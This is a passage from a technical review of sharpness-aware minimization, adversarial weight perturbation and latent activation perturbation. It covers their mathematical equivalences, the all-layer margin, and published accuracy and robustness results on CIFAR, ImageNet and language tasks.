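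A similar identity covers perturbations of the activations $h$ that enter a layer with weights $W$. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, note that replacing $h$ by $h + Ah$, for any matrix $A$, has the same effect as replacing $W$ by $W + WA$. If $h is nonzero, every change in $h$ can be written as $Ah$ for some $A$. They use this to connect flatness, a property of the weights, with robustness to small changes in the features a network computes.

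### A weight adversary can cover every bounded input attack

Now let the layer be the first one, so that $h$ is the input $x$. An attack that adds $\delta$ to the input shifts $z$ by $W\delta$. The weight change $W\delta\, x^\top / \|x\|^2$ produces the same shift, and its size is at most $\|W\|_2\,\epsilon/\|x\|$ if $\delta$ has length at most $\epsilon$. Here $\|W\|_2$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. With

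$$\rho \;\ge\; \frac{\|W\|_2\,\epsilon}{\|x\|}$$

a per-example weight adversary can therefore reproduce every bounded input attack that acts through the first layer. To cover a whole training set, $\rho$ has to satisfy this condition for the shortest input.

The required radius can be small. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values. If their root mean square is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the image vector has length 27.7. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74. To match this in a fully connected first layer, the weight adversary needs a radius of about 6% of $\|W\|_2$.

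The converse fails because the weight adversary can produce shifts that no small input change can. Suppose the first layer passes one input coordinate through unchanged and multiplies the other by 0.01. An input attack with $\epsilon = 0.1$ can move the second output by at most 0.001, but for an input of length 1, a weight change of size 0.1 can move it by 0.1. Per-example weight perturbation is thus a strict relaxation of input attacks, with the usual risk that the larger set of shifts is too hard to train against.

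A version of this result also holds for gradients. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) shows that a network's sensitivity to its input $x$ is at most $\|W\|_2/\|x\|$ times its sensitivity to the first layer's weights $W$. Low sensitivity to the weights on a given example therefore limits sensitivity to the input, unless $W$ is very large or $x$ is very small.

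In *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) compare $Wx + W\delta$ with the output under a weight change, and suggest informally that resistance to one kind of perturbation should help with the other. The derivation above supports this for a per-example adversary with a large enough radius. The usual form of SAM does not automatically meet either condition.

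### What sharing costs

Consider two examples with activations $h_1 = (1, 0)$ and $h_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$, both of length 1, and a layer with a single output. With separate weight changes, the adversary can shift either output by 1 in either direction at a cost of 1. A shared change $(a, b)$ has to satisfy two equations at once:

- To shift both outputs by $+1$, it needs $a = 1$ and $0.8a + 0.6b = 1$. The solution is $(1, 1/3)$, with length about 1.05.
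- To shift the first by $+1$ and the second by $-1$, it needs $a = 1$ and $0.8a + 0.6b = -1$. The solution is $(1, -3)$, with length about 3.16.

A shared adversary with radius 1 could therefore move the outputs in opposite directions by only about 0.32 each, less than a third as far as separate adversaries could. Moving both outputs in the same direction takes only a slightly larger perturbation than moving one, because the two activation vectors are similar.

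Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between two activation vectors of length 1. Shifting both outputs by $+1$ requires a weight perturbation with a norm of at least $\sqrt{2/(1+c)}$, while shifting one by $+1$ and the other by $-1$ requires at least $\sqrt{2/(1-c)}$. At $c = 0.99$, these minimum norms are about 1.00 and 14.1. If the vectors are identical, no weight perturbation of any size can shift their outputs in opposite directions.

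Even when examples do not interfere with each other, a single weight change has to be larger to shift all of them than to shift one. If $N$ examples have activations of equal length at right angles, a single weight change can shift them in any pattern, but it has to be $\sqrt{N}$ times as large as the change for one example, or about 11 times as large for a batch of 128. If a batch has more examples than $h$ has coordinates, there are also patterns of shifts that no weight change can produce.

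An adversarial weight perturbation shared across examples is therefore strongest when many examples are vulnerable to the same change, and weak when each is vulnerable to a different one. ReLU activations are never negative, so the angle between two of them is at most 90 degrees. In a layer that takes them as input, shifting two examples' outputs in opposite directions never takes a smaller weight perturbation than shifting them in the same direction by the same amounts.

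### Weights shared across positions

Giving each example its own weight change does not fully restore the equivalence in modern networks, because most layers apply the same weights many times to one example. A transformer language model, for instance, applies each weight matrix to every token in the text. If two copies of a token reach a layer with the same activations, any weight change shifts both copies equally, but latent adversarial training (LAT), which perturbs activations directly, can shift them in different directions.

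In *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2023) call a network a "pure" MLP if only one token updates each weight matrix. The simplest fully connected networks are pure MLPs, but transformers and convolutional networks are not. The paper's theory links flat minima to the robustness of hidden features in pure networks. To extend it to transformers, they assume training with perturbations such as separate weight noise for each token.

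Research on prompts gives an idea of how restrictive it is to share one weight change across token positions in a real language model. Dherin and colleagues study a transformer block, where an attention layer gathers information from other tokens and fully connected layers process the result. They prove that removing part of the prompt and changing the first fully connected matrix by the rank-one formula leaves the block's output for a given token unchanged. In a ten-layer test network, the outputs agreed to about one part in a million. But the required change differs from token to token. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) also derives rank-one updates that depend on the token position.

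Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, looked for the best single change to use at every position. If token $i$ has activations $a_i$ and needs the shift $d_i$, the matrix with the smallest total squared error is

$$M = \Big(\sum_i d_i a_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i a_i a_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

provided that the second sum is invertible. They removed an instruction from the prompt of Gemma 3 1B, a small open language model, and replaced it with fixed changes of this kind in every layer, together with fixed shifts.

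| Task | Accuracy with the instruction | Accuracy with shared changes |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100% | 100% |
| French to English words | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Spanish to English words | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Capital of a country | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Looking up an invented dictionary of 32 entries | 100% | 91% |

Sharing does not reduce performance on the arithmetic tasks but reduces it greatly on capitals. Some of that loss may come from overfitting instead, because Mazzawi and colleagues found that the fitted changes can also overfit to the wording of the examples. The experiment also imitates helpful prompts, whereas an adversary needs only one damaging pattern of shifts and can choose one that loses little of its effect when shared.

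Convolutional layers have the same limitation. A 3-by-3 filter over three colour channels has 27 weights, but its output for a 32-by-32 image has 1,024 values. Changing the filter can therefore shift that output along at most 27 independent directions. Matching a weight change with an activation change is easier. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) shows that every change to the filter matches some change to the incoming activations if the layer outputs fewer values than it receives and its matrix has full rank.

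Biases are the extreme case of sharing, because changing $b$ by $\beta$ in a layer $z = Wh + b$ shifts $z$ by $\beta$ for every example and every position, whatever $h$ is. An adversary that perturbs only the bias is therefore equivalent to an activation adversary that must apply the same shift to all inputs. Mazzawi and colleagues show that if examples need different shifts, the best common shift in the least-squares sense is their mean. For two examples that need shifts of $+1$ and $-1$, the best common shift is zero.

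A bias removes the exception for $h = 0$. It acts like a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so an adversary that perturbs the weights and the bias together can shift one example's output by up to $\rho\sqrt{\|h\|^2 + 1}$.

### The all-layer margin

SAM perturbs every layer of a network at once, so we need to extend the single-layer result. For this we can use the all-layer margin, which Wei and Ma (2021) define in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification* as the smallest combined perturbation of all layers that makes the model misclassify a given example.

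Write the network as a series of layers $f_1, \dots, f_k$, and let $h_0 = x$ be the input. The adversary chooses a perturbation $\delta_i$ for each layer, and the network computes

$$h_i = f_i(h_{i-1}) + \delta_i\,\|h_{i-1}\|$$

Each layer thus receives activations that the earlier perturbations have already altered. The all-layer margin of an example with label $y$ is

$$\mu(x, y) = \min_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_k} \sqrt{\sum_i \|\delta_i\|^2} \quad\text{such that the network misclassifies } x$$

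The margin is zero if the network already misclassifies the example. Multiplying $\delta_i$ by $\|h_{i-1}\|$, the same factor that appears in the single-layer equivalence, balances the perturbations across layers whose activations differ in size.

Wei and Ma use this margin to bound the error on new data. For networks that classify all $n$ training examples correctly, with high probability and up to a constant factor,

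$$\text{test error} \;\lesssim\; \frac{\sum_i C_i}{\sqrt{n}}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\mu(x_j,y_j)^2}}\;\log^2 n \;+\; \zeta$$

where $C_i$ measures the complexity of layer $i$ and $\zeta$ is a small remainder. The layer complexities add up, whereas in bounds based only on the margin of the network's output, factors from each layer can multiply. With 20 layers and a factor of 2 for each, that is the difference between 40 and about a million.

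The proof uses one direction of the weight-activation equivalence, that small activation shifts can compensate for small differences between two networks' layers. Networks whose layers differ slightly therefore have nearly the same all-layer margins, so a limited number of networks can represent all the others, as a bound of this type requires.

The examples with the smallest margins dominate the bound. If every margin is 0.5, the square root in the formula equals 2. If 1% of the margins then fall to 0.01, it rises to about 10.

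In a fully connected network without biases, an example's all-layer margin equals the length of the smallest weight change that makes the network misclassify that one example. This holds when perturbations are allowed only at the matrix multiplications, as in Wei and Ma's analysis of neural networks. Wei and Ma do not state this result, but it follows from applying the single-layer argument to each layer in turn.

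1. Suppose weight changes $V_1, V_2, \dots$ cause a misclassification. Set $\delta_i = V_i h_{i-1}/\|h_{i-1}\|$, where $h_{i-1}$ is the input that layer $i$ receives in the perturbed network. These shifts reproduce every activation in that network, and $\|\delta_i\| \le \|V_i\|_F$. The margin is therefore at most the length of the weight change.
2. Suppose shifts $\delta_1, \delta_2, \dots$ cause a misclassification. Set $V_i = \delta_i h_{i-1}^\top/\|h_{i-1}\|$. These weight changes reproduce the same activations, and $\|V_i\|_F = \|\delta_i\|$. The smallest weight change is therefore at most as long as the margin.

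If some $h_{i-1}$ is zero, neither perturbation has an effect at that layer, so both can be set to zero. The two minima are therefore equal.

This gives a theoretical justification for perturbing weights separately for each example, which the usual argument for SAM does not provide. Wei and Ma's bound depends directly on the worst direction for each example, unlike the PAC-Bayes bound behind SAM. They extend it to attacked inputs by taking the smallest all-layer margin over all allowed versions of the input. This minimum corresponds to adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) with a separate weight change for each image.

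As a numerical guarantee, the bound is no better than competing bounds. With 50,000 training examples, and ignoring the constant, it falls below 1 only if the sum of the $C_i$ times the square-root term is less than about 1.9. Setting any layer's weights to zero makes the classification fail, so no margin can exceed the size of the smallest layer's weights. If complexity is measured from zero weights, each $C_i$ is at least the size of its layer's weights. The product is therefore at least the number of layers, which exceeds 1.9 for any network with two or more layers.

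### What this explains about small groups in SAM

The all-layer margin helps explain why SAM tends to work better when smaller groups of examples share a perturbation. Suppose each training example gets its own worst weight change within radius $\rho$. In a fully connected network, the share of examples misclassified under these changes is exactly the share with an all-layer margin of at most $\rho$. Sharpness for groups of one is thus closely related to the quantity in Wei and Ma's bound. Sharpness for the full training set measures the damage from a single weight change shared by all the examples, so it can be low even when many individual margins are small. Foret and colleagues found that sharpness over smaller groups carried more information about the generalization gap, which fits this account.

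*Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting* proposes δ-SAM, which approximates per-example perturbation with less compute. It keeps one perturbation per batch but gives some examples more influence over it.

The weights come from a simplified model of the loss. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of example $i$'s loss $\ell_i$, and assume that $\ell_i$ curves only along $g_i$, so its Hessian is $a_i g_i g_i^\top$ with $a_i > 0$. Perturbing the example by $\rho g_i/\|g_i\|$ then changes its gradient by $\rho\, a_i \|g_i\|\, g_i$. The average of these changes over the batch is proportional to the gradient of a weighted loss in which example $i$ has weight $a_i\|g_i\|$, and a single backward pass can compute that gradient.

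To estimate the weights, the method draws one random perturbation $r$ of the model's parameters $w$ and measures each example's loss at $w$, $w + r$ and $w - r$:

$$\text{weight}_i = \frac{|\ell_i(w+r) + \ell_i(w-r) - 2\ell_i(w)|}{\max\big(|\ell_i(w+r) - \ell_i(w-r)|,\; \eta\big)}$$

The numerator measures curvature, the denominator measures slope, and $\eta$ prevents division by a number close to zero. The trainer moves the weights to increase the weighted loss, then computes the update from the unweighted loss. The three extra forward passes need no gradients, so δ-SAM takes about 18% longer than SAM on average. With batches of 16, true per-example perturbation took about seven times as long as δ-SAM.

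The paper compares the methods by fine-tuning a language model on two small tasks, MRPC (deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases) and RTE (deciding whether one sentence implies another). The adversarial loss is the average loss when each example gets its own weight perturbation of radius 0.05. Accuracy is the median of five runs.

| Method | Adversarial loss, MRPC | Adversarial loss, RTE | Accuracy, MRPC | Accuracy, RTE |
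|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.93 | 2.97 | 84.6% | 67.9% |
| SAM | 0.62 | 0.78 | 86.8% | 68.6% |
| δ-SAM | 0.59 | 0.75 | 87.5% | 69.3% |
| Per-example perturbation | 0.50 | 0.65 | 88.2% | 70.0% |

Shared SAM provides most of the resistance to per-example perturbations. δ-SAM closes about a quarter of the remaining gap in adversarial loss and half of the gap in accuracy, though the accuracy differences are small, since 0.7 points on these test sets is two or three examples. δ-SAM's reweighting changes which examples the adversary gives most weight to, but a small weight change shared across examples still cannot push two similar examples in opposite directions.

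### Same loss, different training updates

Even for one example and one layer, the two methods can train the network differently. Suppose a weight change $V$ and an activation shift $d = Vh$ have produced the same perturbed output, and let $g$ now be the gradient of the loss at that output. LAT holds the shift $d$ fixed while it computes the update, so the gradient that reaches $h$ is $W^\top g$. SAM holds $V$ fixed, so the gradient is

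$$(W + V)^\top g \;=\; W^\top g \;+\; \frac{d^\top g}{\|h\|^2}\,h$$

for the rank-one $V$. The adversary chose $d$ to raise the loss, so $d^\top g$ is normally positive, and the extra term trains the earlier layers to make $h$ shorter. Shorter activations weaken the weight adversary because its shift is proportional to $\|h\|$. A fixed activation radius creates the opposite incentive, to make the activations larger. The two updates agree only if the activation radius is $\rho\|h\|$ and the trainer also differentiates through that radius.

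Experiments on mislabelled data suggest that this extra term matters. *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* (Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan, 2024) studies SAM with a separate perturbation for each example. It begins with a linear classifier, where the perturbation lowers the score for the training label by exactly $\rho\|x\|$, as the single-layer result predicts. This gives more influence to examples that the model already fits well. With $\rho\|x\| = 1$, the gradient for an example with a score of $+3$ for its label is about 2.5 times as large as it would be without the perturbation, while the gradient for one with a score of $-3$ is only 3% larger. Since a model usually fits correctly labelled examples first, those examples keep their influence for longer.

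A shared perturbation did not have this effect. In the linear experiments, the per-example version helped at radii up to 0.18, but the shared version gave little benefit early in training unless the radius was very large, such as 100,000 in one run. The shared perturbation shifts each example roughly in proportion to how badly the model fits it, so it concentrates on high-loss examples, many of which have wrong labels.

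The explanation is different in deeper networks. Baek and colleagues split each example's gradient into the error in the output and the Jacobian, which describes how the output responds to the weights, then applied SAM's perturbation to one part at a time. The table shows the best test accuracy during training for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong.

| Training method | Best test accuracy |
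|---|---|
| SGD | 52.5% |
| SAM, output error only | 54.1% |
| SAM, Jacobian only | 69.2% |
| Full per-example SAM | 69.5% |
| SGD with penalties on the last hidden activations and last-layer weights | 60.8% |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from perturbing the Jacobian. For a two-layer linear network, Baek and colleagues prove that this perturbation approximately adds two penalties, one on the length of the hidden activations and one on the last layer's weights. The activation penalty is the extra term in the equation above, and it arises because the gradient passes back through perturbed weights.

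With wrong labels in the training data, adding these two penalties directly to SGD recovered about half of SAM's advantage, but without them it recovered only about 1 point out of 8. Shortening the activations is therefore an important part of SAM's effect on mislabelled data but a small part on clean data. These experiments used no data augmentation and replaced batch normalization, so the accuracies are lower than with standard CIFAR-10 recipes. Baek and colleagues did not train with activation attacks for comparison.

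### SAM on normalization layers

If SAM can work by shifting activations, it should also work when it perturbs only the few weights that shift them most directly. A normalization layer brings its activations to a standard mean and spread, then multiplies each channel by a trained scale and adds a trained offset. Perturbing the offset shifts every activation in a channel by the same amount, as perturbing a bias does, while perturbing the scale shifts each activation in proportion to its normalized value.

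*Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs* (Müller, Rolnick and colleagues, 2023) restricted SAM's perturbation to these scales and offsets, typically about 0.1% of the weights or less, but still trained the whole network. For a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100, test accuracy was 80.7% with SGD, 83.1% with full SAM and 84.2% with the restricted version. Perturbing an equally small random selection of weights gave only 81.0%, so perturbing few weights does not by itself explain the gain. A small vision transformer on CIFAR-100 reached 64.4% without SAM, 66.6% with full SAM and 69.1% with the restricted version. On ImageNet the results were mixed, and the best ResNet-50 score (78.1%) came from a variant that perturbed all the weights.

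The restricted version did not reduce the network's sharpness. One worst-case measure of sharpness was 0.071 for SGD, 0.048 for full SAM and 0.090 for the restricted version, which was the most accurate of the three. Müller and colleagues conclude that reduced sharpness cannot be the only reason SAM works.

The result is consistent with the view that useful weight perturbations act as structured shifts of the activations, but it does not establish this, because Müller and colleagues did not compare their method with direct activation perturbation. They also tested the opposite restriction, perturbing everything except the normalization layers. For most variants of SAM, this worked about as well as full SAM once they increased the radius, though for some it reduced accuracy substantially. Perturbing the normalization layers is therefore usually enough to get SAM's benefit, but often not necessary.

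### Other places where the equivalence fails

Many networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the layer's output. An attack on the input changes both the layer's output and the copy that bypasses the layer, whereas a change to the layer's weights affects only the layer's output. Dherin and colleagues handle skip connections in transformers by adding a second correction, a vector that shifts the block's output directly. An adversary that can change only the layer's weight matrix can't add this vector, so it may be unable to reproduce the attack.

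With a fixed $\rho$, the largest possible shift also grows in proportion to the length of an example's activation vector, while LAT with a fixed $\epsilon$ sets the same limit for every example. This difference is small immediately after layer normalization, which gives the activations at every position roughly the same length before the trained scale and offset. SAM's single radius covers the whole network, whereas LAT usually attacks a few chosen layers, each with its own radius.

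The equivalence also depends on how the perturbations are limited. It pairs a limit on the Frobenius norm of $V$ with a limit on the Euclidean norm of the activation shift. If the activation adversary may instead move each coordinate by up to $\epsilon$, the matching weight adversary has a separate limit of $\epsilon/\|h\|$ on the norm of each row of $V$. SAM uses a single radius for all rows, so a large change in one row leaves less room for changes in the others.

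## Does perturbing activations bring the same gains in accuracy and robustness?

On small images, training with perturbed activations improves accuracy and robustness by roughly as much as training with perturbed weights. This comparison is based on separate experiments with different baselines. No published test, including in 2025 and 2026, appears to compare an activation adversary with a weight adversary under the same protocol.

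### All-layer margin optimization

Wei and Ma designed all-layer margin optimization (AMO) to increase the all-layer margin, the smallest combined perturbation of all layers that makes a network misclassify an example. The margin is hard to compute, so AMO searches for a perturbation that is small but raises the loss a lot. For an example $x$ with label $y$, it tries to maximize

$$\ell\big(F(x,\delta),\, y\big) - \lambda\|\delta\|^2$$

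where $F(x,\delta)$ is the network's output when a separate vector $\delta_j$ perturbs each chosen layer $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large perturbations. Each training step on a WideResNet works as follows.

1. Set $\delta$ to zero for every example, with one vector for each convolutional layer in the network's blocks.
2. Compute the gradient of each example's loss with respect to $\delta$, and take one ascent step, $\delta = 0.01\,\nabla_\delta \ell$.
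3. Run the network again. After computing each layer's activations $h_j$, replace them with $h_j + \|h_j\|\,\delta_j$.
4. Hold $\delta$ fixed, compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, and update them.

This takes two gradient computations per update, as SAM does. Taking more ascent steps made little difference, which also matches the experience with SAM.

AMO differs from SAM mainly in using a separate perturbation for each example and in the size of that perturbation. SAM always rescales the gradient to length $\rho$, while AMO does not rescale it. With a single step from zero, $\lambda$ has no effect. To first order, AMO therefore adds $0.01\,\|\nabla_\delta \ell\|^2$ to each example's loss, so an example that the network already fits well gets almost no perturbation.

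In another respect, AMO is closer to SAM than fixed-radius latent adversarial training (LAT) is. The shift in step 3 is proportional to $\|h_j\|$, and the weight gradient in step 4 passes through that factor. Training can therefore weaken the attack by shrinking the activation norms. SAM creates the same incentive when each example has its own weight perturbation.

The table shows Wei and Ma's error rates for WideResNet-28-10.

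| Training data | SGD | AMO |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard augmentation | 3.82% | 3.00% |
| CIFAR-10, no augmentation | 8.28% | 6.47% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% random labels | 8.17% | 6.01% |
| CIFAR-100, standard augmentation | 18.85% | 17.78% |
| CIFAR-100, no augmentation | 30.04% | 24.67% |

As with SAM, the gains are largest where overfitting is worst. Wei and Ma also tuned dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, and got errors of 3.52% on CIFAR-10 and 18.77% on CIFAR-100. They take this as evidence that worst-case perturbations help more than random ones, although dropout and AMO differ in more than the direction of the perturbation.

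To combine AMO with adversarial training (AT), Wei and Ma updated $\delta$ and the input perturbation together at each of ten PGD steps. Error on attacked CIFAR-10 images fell from 45.47% to 42.38% for WideResNet-28-10. Storing perturbations for every layer took so much memory that they had to halve the baseline's batch size, and they also changed the learning rate and weight decay. With the smaller WideResNet-16-10, they kept all three settings at the baseline's values and error still fell from 48.75% to 45.94%, so the changed settings probably explain little of the improvement.

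### How the gains compare with those of SAM and AWP

*Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning* (Li, 2026) introduced a more recent method for perturbing activations, Learning to Perturb Activations (LPA). LPA perturbs one fairly deep layer and uses the same perturbation for all examples of a class. The perturbation raises the loss for classes with below-average accuracy and lowers it for the others, so LPA is only partly adversarial.

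The next table gives error rates for WideResNet-28-10 with and without each method. In the layerwise method, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2017) perturbed the activations of every convolutional block.

| Method | Perturbed | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | Weights | 3.5% → 2.7% | 18.8% → 16.5% |
| AMO | Activations | 3.82% → 3.00% | 18.85% → 17.78% |
| Layerwise | Activations | 4.00% → 3.62% | 19.25% → 17.1% |
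| LPA | Activations | 3.89% → 3.06% | 18.85% → 16.48% |

AMO's gain matches SAM's on CIFAR-10 and is about half as large on CIFAR-100. The comparison is only a rough one, because Wei and Ma report the lowest validation error at any point in a single run, whereas Foret and colleagues report the average test error of five runs. Foret and colleagues also gave their SGD baseline extra epochs, and Wei and Ma did not. Chance alone is unlikely to explain AMO's gains, however, since the five-run averages for this network had 95% intervals of only 0.1 to 0.2 points either way.

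The LPA figures need more caution because Li's baseline may come from earlier work rather than a matching run. Its errors, 3.89% and 18.85%, are identical to the published figures that Sankaranarayanan and colleagues quote for this network trained with dropout, yet Li lists dropout separately with lower errors.

AMO's robustness gains of 2.8 and 3.1 points are about the same size as those from adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), though on different networks. On a PreAct ResNet-18, AWP raised the best accuracy under PGD by 2.6 points in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, and by 3.2 points (from 52.3% to 55.5%) when Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison. But AWP's gain over plain AT on a larger network was only 1.4 points under AutoAttack, and Wei and Ma tested AMO only with PGD. They also report only the best checkpoint, so their results don't show whether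 AMO matches AWP's main achievement, which is preventing robustness from declining later in training.

Recent papers come close to comparing weight and activation perturbations directly, but don't do so. Li compares LPA with SAM only on training time, reporting an overhead of about 18% for LPA and about 30% for SAM. The SAM figure is surprisingly low, since SAM normally almost doubles training time. Li also argues that LPA leads to flat minima because a weight change can reproduce any activation shift. This is true for a single example, but LPA applies the same shift to a whole class.

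Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, but both methods perturb weights. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with SAM or with random weight noise, then added noise to the finished weights to imitate errors in analog chips. They averaged each result over three trained networks and ten draws of noise. SAM gave the best accuracy when the test noise was small, but did poorly when it was large. Without test noise, none of the networks trained with random noise beat ordinary training (79.3%). A similar comparison of AMO and per-example SAM, with equal effort spent tuning each radius, would answer this section's question much better than the table above.

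### Early attacks on hidden layers

Computer vision researchers attacked hidden layers before either SAM or AWP existed. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues wanted a regularizer that cost almost nothing, so they reused gradients that training had already computed:

1. During the backward pass on one batch, store the sign of the gradient at every convolutional block.
2. During the forward pass on the next batch, add the stored signs to the activations of the same blocks, scaled by a small factor.
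3. Update the weights, and store the new gradients for the following batch.

Each example thus receives a perturbation computed for an unrelated example, usually one of a different class. At one setting, these perturbations cut the accuracy of an ordinary network from 92.4% to 21.7%, so they did not act like random noise. When the researchers applied the previous batch's gradients only to the images, accuracy hardly changed. Many examples therefore seem to share weak directions in hidden layers, which a shared weight perturbation also relies on.

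The method raised accuracy from 68.2% to 71.4% for a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, and from 56.1% to 59.2% for AlexNet, an older network, on ImageNet. Most of the benefit came from perturbing deeper layers. For a VGG network on CIFAR-10, perturbing only the earliest layers raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.5%, while perturbing the deeper layers as well raised it to 91.3%.

In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the layerwise method was more accurate on clean images than adversarial training on the inputs, but less accurate under attack. It gave 91.2% accuracy on clean images and 68.4% under a strong fast gradient sign attack, compared with 88.7% and 77.1% for adversarial training on the inputs. Ordinary training gave 89.4% and 34.7%. However, the attack took only a single step, and networks can resist single-step attacks while failing completely against PGD.

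Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, used hidden layers to improve robustness instead. They took networks already adversarially trained with PGD and attacked their activations directly. They set the attack radius for each layer in proportion to how far adversarial images moved that layer's activations. Even with this limit, the later part of a network on its own was usually easier to fool than the whole network.

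They then fine-tuned each network for one to five epochs on a weighted sum of two losses, one with the input attacked and one with a single hidden layer attacked. They called this latent adversarial training, an early use of the name. The table compares this method with the same amount of further training on attacked inputs only. Robust accuracy is accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine.

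| Dataset | Robust, AT | Robust, LAT | Clean, AT | Clean, LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.2% | 53.0% | 87.3% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.2% | 26.4% | 60.4% | 60.9% |
| SVHN | 53.5% | 60.0% | 91.9% | 91.7% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 16.0% | 20.1% | 91.8% | 89.9% |

Random noise at the same hidden layer had almost no effect, giving 46.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. LAT's gain of nearly 7 points from two epochs of fine-tuning is large, but it may be overstated because Kumari and colleagues report the best-performing layer for each dataset and measure robustness with PGD alone. The starting networks may also have been trained past their most robust point, since robust overfitting was not yet well known in 2019. If so, LAT may have partly recovered robustness that early stopping would have preserved.

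### Catastrophic overfitting in single-step training

Multi-step attacks make adversarial training slow, so several groups tried training with the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM). This often leads to catastrophic overfitting, which *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) describes as a sudden fall in accuracy under PGD to nearly 0% while accuracy under FGSM rises rapidly.

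Catastrophic overfitting can happen within a single epoch, and it occurs because the attack used in training has stopped working. Robust overfitting is a different problem that develops gradually and under strong attacks.

FGSM relies on the loss rising in a straight line from the original image to the edge of the allowed region. Suppose the loss along the attack direction is instead $4t(1-t)$, where $t = 0$ is the original image and $t = 1$ is the full step. The slope at $t = 0$ is positive, so FGSM jumps to $t = 1$, where the loss is zero. PGD takes smaller steps and finds the maximum loss of 1 near $t = 0.5$. A network can therefore reach a low loss in single-step training by curving its loss surface, without becoming robust. Park and Lee (2021) plotted loss surfaces in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* and found that networks after catastrophic overfitting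 had highly curved surfaces and remained vulnerable to perturbations smaller than the full step.

Their remedy, single-step latent adversarial training (SLAT), perturbs the input and the outputs of two early groups of layers at once. The backward pass that FGSM needs for the image gradient already computes the gradients at those layers, so SLAT takes hardly any extra time. Each perturbation is the sign of the local gradient times 8/255. To first order, this adds a penalty on the absolute size of the gradients,

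$$\sum_k \eta_k \,\big\|\nabla_{h_k}\ell\big\|_1$$

where $h_k$ is the input or one of the perturbed layers and $\eta_k$ is the step size. Park and Lee argue that smaller gradients keep the loss surface closer to a straight line, so that a single step remains a good attack. The argument relies on a rough approximation of the curvature, but measurements on trained networks agree with it.

The networks were WideResNet-28-10s trained on CIFAR-10, with changes to each pixel value limited to 8. Gradient alignment, an alternative remedy, penalizes input gradients that change direction when the image changes slightly.

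| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 87.4% | 0.0% | 101 minutes |
| SLAT | 85.9% | 44.6% | 105 minutes |
| FGSM with gradient alignment | 82.9% | 46.2% | 298 minutes |
| Seven-step PGD | 84.9% | 48.7% | 383 minutes |

SLAT gives most of the robustness of PGD training in just over a quarter of the time, and its clean accuracy is a percentage point higher. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy was the same as with PGD training (59.6%), but its AutoAttack accuracy was 3 percentage points lower, at 23.0%.

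SLAT addresses catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse in robustness, while AWP addresses robust overfitting, a gradual decline. AMO and the fine-tuning method of Kumari and colleagues both use multi-step attacks, which largely avoid catastrophic overfitting. Neither paper measures whether its method slows robust overfitting. The 2017 layerwise method targets ordinary overfitting on clean images.

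SLAT's robustness depends heavily on which layers are perturbed. When Park and Lee moved the latent perturbations to two later groups of layers, accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 0.0%. Perturbing all four groups restored it to 43.6% but lowered clean accuracy to 81.4%. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, by contrast, had found that the deeper layers brought most of the gain in clean accuracy. Park and Lee suggest that early layers matter more for keeping the loss surface straight because a penalty that starts at a given layer controls only that layer and the ones after it.

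## Does perturbing only the weights protect against adversarial inputs?

Training on clean images with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) makes a network harder to fool with extremely small changes to the input, without lowering its accuracy on unmodified images. This protection disappears well before the changes reach the size that researchers normally test. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale reduced a SAM-trained network's accuracy to under 1%.

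Zhang and colleagues nevertheless propose SAM as a lightweight substitute for adversarial training (AT) when accuracy is the priority. They support this with a simple mathematical model and many experiments.

### One robust feature and many weak ones

In the model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. A single robust feature $x_1$ equals $y$ with probability $p > 0.5$ and $-y$ otherwise. Small perturbations cannot change its sign. The other $n$ features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small. The sum of many weak features is informative about $y$, even though each is almost useless alone. An adversary who shifts every weak feature by $\epsilon$ towards the wrong class can remove much of that information.

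The classifier takes the sign of a weighted sum of the features. Its robustness depends on $W_R$, the weight on the robust feature divided by the total weight on the weak ones. The best value for clean data follows from adding up the evidence. The robust feature contributes $x_1 \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ to the log-odds of the label, and each weak feature contributes $2\eta x_i$, so

$$W_R^{*} = \frac{\ln p - \ln(1-p)}{2n\eta}$$

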